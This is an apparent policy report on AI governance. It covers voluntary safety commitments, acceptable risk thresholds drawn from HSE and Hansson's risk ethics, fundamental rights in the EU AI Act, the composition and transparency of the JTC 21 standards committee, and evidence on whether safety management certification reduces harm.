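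The White House has preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

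### Do companies keep their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the companies based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

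These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and it may have good security reasons for saying little. Still, the public can't rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

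The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader ranking, the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six domains, and Anthropic led in five of the domains, according to Krishan. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic came first overall, but that the industry was failing to address "existential" threats. In the previous edition, in December 2025, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI each received. Google DeepMind received a C, and the five other companies received a D or D−.

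The index is a useful comparison of companies, but it doesn't measure how often they keep their commitments. A company can also lose marks for never making a commitment, and the experts have to weigh very different things, such as the quality of a framework and a firm's military contracts.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several lapses. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The company deserves credit for reporting the lapses, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to restore the three-month interval.

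OpenAI faced a more serious allegation in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it was confident that it complied with the law. Before SB 53, OpenAI could simply have clarified its own text, but now a court might have to decide what the text meant at the time of the release.

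Companies sometimes meet their goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters. Anthropic had promised that the system would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The goal was specific and included a clear comparison, though Anthropic made that comparison itself.

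### Staff who raise concerns

Employees are often the first to know that a test was weak or that managers have ignored a threshold. If they keep quiet, a company can break its own protocol without anyone outside noticing.

Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, since a leak could help attackers as well as competitors. But confidentiality rules can also silence criticism. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the assessment may then look more reassuring than it should.

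Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect those who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are more specific than generally telling staff to speak up, but Anthropic is responsible for keeping them.

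SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who gives METR information without permission may have less protection than one who reports to the government.

Amodei proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun doing so. These evaluators could find some evidence themselves, without a researcher risking her job to pass it on. They would still need the company's permission to publish anything confidential.

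## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An outside evaluator can check a developer's estimate of a risk, but the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. Under prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, the provider has to decide that, because CEN-CENELEC sets no acceptable level and Annex C, on criteria for fundamental rights, is only informative.

The draft does require providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what people currently accept as good practice in technology. That helps in a mature industry, but in a young one common practice may be what most companies find convenient, so a provider needs some other way to justify the level of risk it accepts. Safety regulators have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for risks of death.

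### As low as reasonably practicable

A British law of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". They can stop adding precautions only when the money, time or effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. If a machine guard costs £30,000 and prevents injuries valued at £20,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the employer would probably still have to buy it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

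The employer first decides how much risk is acceptable, but that decision isn't final. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can disagree with it, and HSE bases its principles on what courts have required.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three kinds of criteria that regulators use. Equity criteria give everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually through a maximum risk for any individual. Utility criteria compare the costs of a precaution with its benefits. Technology criteria require the best available controls, much like the European draft's reference to the state of the art. Used alone, equity criteria can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and utility criteria set no upper limit on risk. Technology criteria could require excessive controls, such as a medicine factory's clean rooms in a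 furniture factory.

HSE combines all three, and offers these figures for one person's yearly risk of death:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

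HSE argues that the lowest figure, one in a million, is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and that people accept similar risks when they use gas or electricity. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. Risks in most British industries are far below those limits. In construction, for example, 1 worker in 21,438 died in 1999/2000.

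HSE says that such boundaries come from deliberation and negotiation, and that the figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense. Companies don't always treat them that way. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry uses the HSE document widely, and they criticise the results in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

Public concern can also outweigh statistical evidence that a risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people. The historical death rate was low, but a public consultation showed that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone responsible for other people's children.

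### A billion users

A yearly risk of death of one in a million sounds negligible to one person. In a country of 60 million people, it means 60 deaths a year. If an AI system exposes a billion users to the same risk, it means 1,000 deaths a year.

HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to a total that society won't accept. It therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it only just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

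Neither criterion would rule out a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people in different countries on different days. Each user's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable", and no single event would kill 50 people. HSE wrote its figures for factories and power stations, so this gap isn't a mistake on its part, but it is a good reason not to copy the figures into an AI company's risk policy.

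A regulator who wanted no more than 10 deaths a year from the chatbot would have to set the limit at 1 in 100 million per user. That limit may be too strict. If the chatbot caused 1,000 deaths but saved 5,000 lives by persuading people to see a doctor in time, withdrawing it would lead to 4,000 more deaths overall. HSE makes the same point about electricity, which kills a few people every year and saves many more.

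Scale also strengthens the case for precautions. A filter that cost $100 million a year and prevented a tenth of the deaths would save 100 lives a year for ten cents per user. The British rule would almost certainly require it, even though each user's risk was already very low.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes risk thresholds for the most capable models. A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies' capability thresholds instead describe what a model can do, without specifying how much risk that creates.

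Under the proposal, a company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. The company then uses that level as its capability threshold in practice.

The steps might work like this, with invented numbers. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that a model with certain laboratory knowledge would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The model would then add about 20 in 10,000, which is 20 times the limit. Safeguards that stopped 95% of the groups from getting help would bring the added risk down to the limit. But if 200 groups would try, the same safeguards would leave it at ten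 times the limit. The company may have no idea how many groups would try, because governments hold most of the intelligence about them.

Koessler and colleagues consider this unreliability the main objection to risk thresholds. They also worry that companies would produce artificially low estimates. But a risk threshold, like the screening company's 90% rule, commits a company before it knows the result. It also lets people compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and pandemics, and leaves companies free to find cheaper safeguards. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This seems right, although a company can easily ignore a threshold that isn't binding.

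The risk levels accepted in other industries offer little guidance for AI. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company could choose almost any number in between and cite a precedent. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to estimate the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

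The total risk a company allows also depends on how it divides up its risks. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. An AI company with a separate limit for each danger could raise the total risk it allows itself just by adding categories.

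At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and have mostly chosen capabilities. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a number of deaths but no maximum probability, so it isn't a complete risk threshold. Anthropic calls some expected harm "low" without giving a numerical limit, and California's lawmakers haven't set one either.

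Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level of risk. Companies already accept risks on everyone's behalf whenever they release a model, though nobody elected them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), however, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and favour regulating how companies manage their risks. Someone would still have to judge whether a well-managed risk is too large, and companies will make that judgement if regulators don't.

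Regulators could ask the public first. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that decision makers involve people alongside the technical analysis, to learn what worries them and why. But consultation takes up people's time, and Kaminski (2023) warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that it can overburden the communities that AI is most likely to harm.

### What expected harm leaves out

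The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has spent much of his career arguing that risks of the same size are not alike, but a threshold for expected harm treats them as if they were.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a manager who minimises expected harm sends him in. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

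Many readers will hesitate to accept ten deaths for the sake of fairness to one man. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a closer case, a choice between a 90% risk of death for one person and a 1% risk for each of a hundred people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so spreading the risk adds only 0.1 expected deaths, which is much easier to accept for the sake of fairness. The two cases suggest that fairness can justify some additional expected deaths, but not an unlimited number.

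Consent also matters. Most people would judge the case very differently if the repairman volunteered than if he were ordered to take the risk. But requiring consent for every imposed risk would let any resident veto all driving in town. The same problem arises with AI. Users at least click "accept", but the victim of a cyberattack that a model made easier never agreed to the risk.

Expected harm also doesn't account for who gains. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm and receive only a small share of the money. This makes no difference in a standard calculation, because a benefit to one person can cancel a risk to another.

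Hansson argues that allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody is too lenient, as the factory example shows, but that allowing only risks that directly benefit the exposed person is too strict, because a stranger's driving does nothing for a pedestrian. People can also benefit by exchanging risks, as drivers do when each endangers the others and gains the freedom to drive. Hansson therefore accepts a risk only if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. He calls this a preliminary proposal, and much depends on what "equitable" means. Under this rule, a developer must be able to explain to a particular woman why it is acceptable to expose her, and showing that the total benefits outweigh the total risks is not enough.

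### Two systems with the same expected harm

Imagine two versions of an app that tells people whether their symptoms need urgent care. Each has a million users and is expected to cause ten deaths a year by falsely reassuring users. Version A makes these mistakes at random, while Version B makes them only with speakers of a minority language, because the company bought a cheap translation system.

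| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly risk for each of them | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Average risk across all users | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A threshold for expected deaths can't distinguish between the two cases. HSE's limit for the public can, because the minority's risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the limit, but only if the company calculates that group's risk separately. Even then, the limit can miss the problem if the minority is larger. If 200,000 users speak the language, each faces a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit, even though all the expected deaths are still in that group.

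Hansson's considerations show what is wrong with version B. The minority accepted the same terms as everyone else, but nobody told them the translation was poor. The other users got a cheaper app, partly because the minority was left worse off.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the company should withdraw the app. Perhaps these people have no doctor who speaks their language, and 25 of them would die each year without the app, compared with ten who die with it. Version B then benefits them, but they don't get a fair share of the safety that other users enjoy, so the company should probably keep the app running and pay for a better translation.

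The choice is harder if spreading the risk evenly causes more deaths. If version A caused 11 deaths and version B caused 10, many people would still prefer A. Far fewer would if A caused 20. Someone who counts only expected harm would prefer B in both cases. Hansson gives no rate for trading lives against fairness, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. That is a reason to want the decision made in public by people voters can remove.

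### Can rights be handled as risks?

So far the harm has been death, which is at least easy to count. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, and some legal scholars think that this is a mistake in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk management accepts a harm that is small enough or unlikely enough.
2. A violation of a right does not become permissible by being small or unlikely.
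3. Conformity with a risk-management standard shows only that the remaining harms are small or unlikely enough.
4. Conformity therefore cannot show that a system respects rights.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards or CE marking (the mark by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law) to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. They argue that this can't work, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the context and a judge has to determine it. A standard that set a limit on unfairness would in effect set an acceptable level of discrimination.

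A formula can hide a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Some measures of fairness in facial recognition use the average error rate across groups. A system that is wrong 1% of the time for three groups and 9% for a fourth has the same 3% average as a system that is wrong 3% of the time for all four. A measure that compares the best and worst groups would reveal the gap in the first system, but its result can change a lot after a slight change in the test. A committee that chose the average because it is more stable would have a sound statistical reason, but its measure would hide the fourth group's higher error rate.

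Gornet and Maxwell would therefore let standards define the measures and require companies to disclose the results, while regulators and judges decide what is acceptable. Kaminski complains more broadly that regulators who treat harms as risks usually start by assuming that people will use the technology, and look only for ways to fix it. They also tend to neglect harms that are hard to quantify, and can pass off policy decisions as technical ones. The draft AI Act required testing against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could test for harm to dignity that way.

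The first premise is mostly true, although a company can adopt a criterion that rules out a harm at any probability. The second premise is ambiguous. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson discusses, asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights violation is a violation. A tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights gives no obvious basis for a lower limit, but if every slight probability counted, nobody would be allowed to drive.

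The premise is much more convincing for violations that have already happened. If the police arrest an innocent man because a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect, they can't answer his complaint by saying the system makes only one such mistake in a million searches. But that doesn't mean they wronged every resident by buying the system. The police can use an estimate of risk to help decide whether to buy the system, but not to determine whether they treated him lawfully.

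Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that standards should take rights into account because many of the dangers of high-risk systems are infringements of rights. Standards can also make engineers aware of rights they might otherwise never consider. This is compatible with most of what Gornet and Maxwell say, since they also want standards to cover processes and measurements. The main disagreement is over what conformity proves. The arrested man could still go to court, but buyers often mistake the CE mark for a guarantee of quality, and could just as easily take it as proof that a system respects their rights.

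### The reply from proportionality

Defenders of the risk approach can answer that rights law also involves weighing. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, governments may limit many rights if the limitation is provided for by law, respects the essence of the right, is necessary, and serves a genuine public interest or protects other people's rights. Courts usually ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the burden is proportionate to the benefit.

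Police might want to run facial recognition in a railway station for two hours to find a kidnapped child. A court might well approve if a law allows it, the child is likely to pass through, and officers with a photograph would probably miss her. The police would probably lose if they ran the same cameras all year to catch people without tickets, because ticket barriers would serve the same purpose.

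The reply is that the second premise needs correcting. An interference with a right is not always a violation, and courts consider its size, among other things. Hansson reaches a similar position with a different argument. He thinks people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, that good reasons can override this right, and that the difficult problem is saying when they do.

Under proportionality, however, a risk isn't acceptable just because it is low. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no limitation. Interfering with other rights requires a good reason, and rarity isn't a good reason. If a company secretly guessed the sexual orientation of one user in a million to sell advertising, the risk might fall below a numerical threshold, but a court would still ask what justified the practice. European discrimination law is similar. If a practice looks neutral but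 puts one group at a disadvantage, an employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. A one-point gap in the hiring software's error rates could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on the reason for it.

The result of the test also depends on who applies it. A provider that weighs its own revenue against other people's rights has a conflict of interest. It often lacks the facts as well, because it sells the cameras before anyone knows whether the police will use them to look for kidnapped children or passengers without tickets.

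Hansson says that a right still exists when good reasons override it, so the person who loses out may still deserve an explanation or compensation. Kaminski points out that risk regulation typically isn't designed to compensate the people it fails to protect.

Conforming to a standard can still provide evidence that a court needs. A standard could require the provider of the station cameras to record error rates for each group of people, and the police to record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The innocent man's lawyer could then ask to see both records.

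## Who writes the standards?

The innocent man's lawyer can ask for those two records only if the provider and the police kept them, which may depend on one sentence in a European standard. A committee called JTC 21 would write that sentence. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and employers usually pay for the experts' time.

### How a sentence gets into a standard

Suppose an expert from a consumer group wants the bias standard to include this requirement: "The provider shall measure error rates separately for people in overlapping groups, such as women with career breaks." The table shows the usual stages the sentence would go through.

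| Stage | Who decides | What could happen to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Request and scope | The Commission, then the committee | The committee defines its subject so narrowly that the sentence falls outside it |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | "Shall" becomes "should" |
| Comments | The draft's editor, then the group | The editor rejects the sentence, and its supporter asks the group to reconsider |
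| Commission review | Commission officials | They ask for a more precise test |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, after collecting comments | Several countries object to the cost of testing |
| Formal vote | National bodies | They accept or reject the whole text |
| Citation | The Commission | It declines to cite a standard that reflects the law badly |
| Objection | The Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | It keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |

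Deciding what a standard covers can settle a moral question before anyone debates it. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft bias standard addresses bias that neither the provider nor the organisation using the system intended. If an employer asked for software that screens out applicants with career breaks, someone reading the standard literally could conclude that it doesn't cover the resulting bias. Discrimination law might still forbid the practice, but engineers working from the standard would have no instruction to look for it.

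In the working group, the editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone who disagrees can request reconsideration. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor circulated answers in December 2025, and the deadline for requests was 4 January. Reading the answers over Christmas would have been harder for a charity with only one expert than for a large company that could divide the work among several employees.

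The European Commission says it reviews draft standards to check that they leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law. These criteria conflict on fairness. If the bias standard set the largest acceptable gap between women and men, it would interpret the law, but if it set no limit, companies could choose their own. The consumer expert's sentence would probably pass this review because it requires only a measurement that others can repeat.

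Only national bodies vote on a draft. To pass the enquiry, it needs the support of enough of them, and their countries must have a large enough share of the population, so Germany's vote carries more weight than Malta's. The draft of EN 18286, for example, attracted 1,288 comments and at first met neither condition. The consumer expert could therefore persuade the whole working group and still lose her sentence because a few large countries opposed it. Each national body forms its position in its own committees, where her organisation may have no representative.

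### Who takes part

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to identify them for a study in January 2025. It found 143 people, of whom more than half were from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that more than 200 experts had registered, so the study missed over a quarter of the committee. If 72 of the 143 were corporate, the corporate share of a committee of 200 could be from 36% to 65%, depending on who the others were. The Commission nevertheless accepted that industry had a majority.

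In spring 2025 the committee surveyed its members and observers about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. Of 195 eligible people, 146 replied. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up a majority. ETUC cautions that the replies may not represent the whole committee.

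Both counts could be roughly right, despite the apparent contradiction. The observatory grouped consultancies with companies, but the survey may have counted a self-employed consultant as independent even if her only client was a technology firm. The survey's majority also combines people with different interests. A professor or a government official doesn't necessarily speak for job applicants, and only about 13 of the 143 people (9%) came from civil society, spread across all the standards.

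Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence, because someone who works on standards full time can comment on every draft. The observatory was also concerned that the committee had held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that Ireland's standards body was responsible for the meeting and that a university hosted the next one. The choice of venue doesn't show that Microsoft shaped any clause, although a charity would have struggled to host the meeting.

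Outsiders know even less about the international committee, SC 42, which doesn't seem to have published a survey like JTC 21's. The observatory told the Commission that small businesses, academics and civil society have less representation at ISO. The Commission didn't dispute this but gave no figures. European consumer and union organisations find it harder to contribute to international standards, partly because the work takes years and costs a lot.

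SC 42's membership matters in Europe because JTC 21 can adopt its texts. In February 2026, for example, ETUC expected an international standard on logging to support at least part of Article 12 of the AI Act, if the Commission approved it. SC 42's choice of subjects also depends on who takes part. At the time, SC 42 was voting on a new project about bias in AI used by healthcare organisations, and ETUC remarked that the healthcare industry was very active in AI standards. Job applicants have no industry to propose projects for them, so they depend on unions and others. Such proposals can succeed. SC 42 is also drafting requirements for AI that nudges people's behaviour, partly to help those who protect consumers and workers.

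### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission replied in August that it didn't hold the documents. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even Commission officials with a login can't look up the experts' employers.

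The observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must therefore ensure an open and balanced process. It made four demands:

- The Commission should publish the experts' affiliations.
- Consultants should disclose which clients they represent.
- The public should be able to read minutes and working documents.
- The Commission should improve the balance of interests.

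The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for the content of standards and how the bodies produce them, a position she found difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She asked 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of the committee's members and their affiliations.

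In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. But the Commission rejected most of the observatory's demands. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI, along with their expertise.

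That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest, but a poor one for keeping affiliations private, because a company could send an engineer and still let the committee publish her name and employer. The argument about legal effect doesn't help anyone who wants to influence a standard, because the committee finishes writing the standard before it has legal effect.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more transparency. She found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, summarised in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete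 steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of each standard before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make those bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions, which her office publicised two days later. Her suggestions are not binding, and they came after the committee had finished EN 18286 and drafted several other standards.

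### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies sell many standards, which helps pay for the work. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of those national bodies. This is a reasonable way to fund a standard for screw threads, but it causes problems when a standard has legal effects. If the screening company claims that it followed a harmonised standard, a rejected applicant's lawyer must read the standard to dispute the claim, and may have to buy it first.

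Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people should have free access to the law, so an overriding public interest justified disclosure. The Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright. Anjinho noted in April 2026 that it also took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

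The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once the Official Journal has cited them. *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) supports "free readability" but defends copyright, so people could presumably read a standard but not copy or resell it. The Commission has also linked the ruling to its plans for reform. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, reports that a Commission official at a March 2026 hearing cited the Court as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible".

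Under the Commission's interpretation, the ruling has applied to EN 18286 since the standard was cited in October 2026. It doesn't apply to working drafts, or to ISO/IEC 42001, which gives no presumption of conformity. A charity may therefore still have to pay to find out what a company's ISO/IEC certificate requires.

### What industry and consensus contribute

Critics of industry's role sometimes underrate what engineers know. Someone who has tried to test hiring software for ethnic bias can explain that employers rarely record applicants' ethnicity, so a clause requiring a comparison between ethnic groups would be useless without a way to get the data. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and because use is voluntary, a strict standard that every developer avoided would protect nobody. Reaching consensus is slow, but a company that has argued over a clause and then accepted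 it has less reason to look for a way around it.

Other groups have more influence in JTC 21 than in most committees that write product standards. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat on the advisory forum that the Commission consults before requesting AI standards. In February 2026, the agency and ANEC presented research based on interviews with people who provide and use high-risk AI, including in employment.

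These organisations can argue for a clause, but they can't vote on it. They also have little money. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. ETUC's grant might pay for a handful of specialists, while a large AI company could easily spend the same amount on one committee.

### Would faster drafting leave people out?

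When CEN-CENELEC sped up work on the AI standards in October 2025, it relied on a small group of experts who were already active. This made sense with so little time left, but it favoured organisations that could afford years of meetings. A charity that joined late could comment on the group's text but had little chance of helping to write it.

Skipping the formal vote matters less, because national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage, as they did with EN 18286. Slow drafting also harms people, since the late standards helped to delay the AI Act's protection for job applicants. An inclusive process does little for those applicants if it produces no standards before the law applies.

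In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal includes clearer deadlines, contributions from other standards organisations when work is urgent or highly specialised, and interim documents that companies could use to support conformity before the full standard is ready. Standards bodies would also have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. New repositories would give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law.

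Reactions to the proposed Standardisation Regulation have been mixed. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, that open-source developer communities would benefit significantly (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press item from the business association SMEunited, warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and a builders' federation, welcomes the objectives but calls for stronger representation for small firms.

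The interim documents are probably the greatest risk to inclusiveness. If companies could rely on one before the public enquiry, they would build their tests around it, and a consumer group that later found a serious gap would be asking them to pay to redo that work. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a short public consultation on each interim document.

The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can write common specifications instead of waiting for a standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, has suggested using them for safety and fundamental rights concerns that harmonised standards don't cover. This would move some ethical choices from a private committee to a public institution, but officials can also draft rules without consulting the people affected. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium),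 therefore recommends clearer safeguards to keep the drafting transparent, inclusive and legitimate.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to examine the proposal. They could use it to require every committee to publish its experts' employers and, for consultants, their clients. Unlike another round of comments, this would add almost no time to writing a standard.

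## Does following a standard change how developers behave?

Suppose the consumer group's expert gets her sentence into the bias standard, so the screening company has to measure error rates for women with career breaks. The company will then have better records, and it might also change a decision, for example by redesigning the software or delaying a release. If the redesign works, fewer qualified women will miss an interview. But the company could also file the error rates and do nothing about them, or redesign the software without making it fairer.

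Studies of AI audits so far mostly measure records, because outsiders can sometimes obtain them. The best evidence on harm comes from older industries.

### Safety certificates and injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO later based ISO 45001 on it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covered an organisation's procedures and set no limit on the number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

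Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed over time. For example, suppose two factories each have ten injuries a year. If injuries fall to seven at the one that gets a certificate and to nine at the other, the method attributes two of the three avoided injuries to the certificate, because one would probably have been avoided anyway.

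On this basis, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. This is a direct measure of harm and probably the best evidence that a management system standard can reduce it, but it isn't proof. A new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year, and this method would attribute the effects of both to the certificate. The US figures also come from employers, who could become less willing to report injuries once they have a certificate to protect.

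The results were less encouraging in six Iranian companies, three of them certified to OHSAS 18001. Only one of the three had a better safety record after certification, and injuries were not detectably lower in certified years. However, six companies are too few to rule out an effect of 20%.

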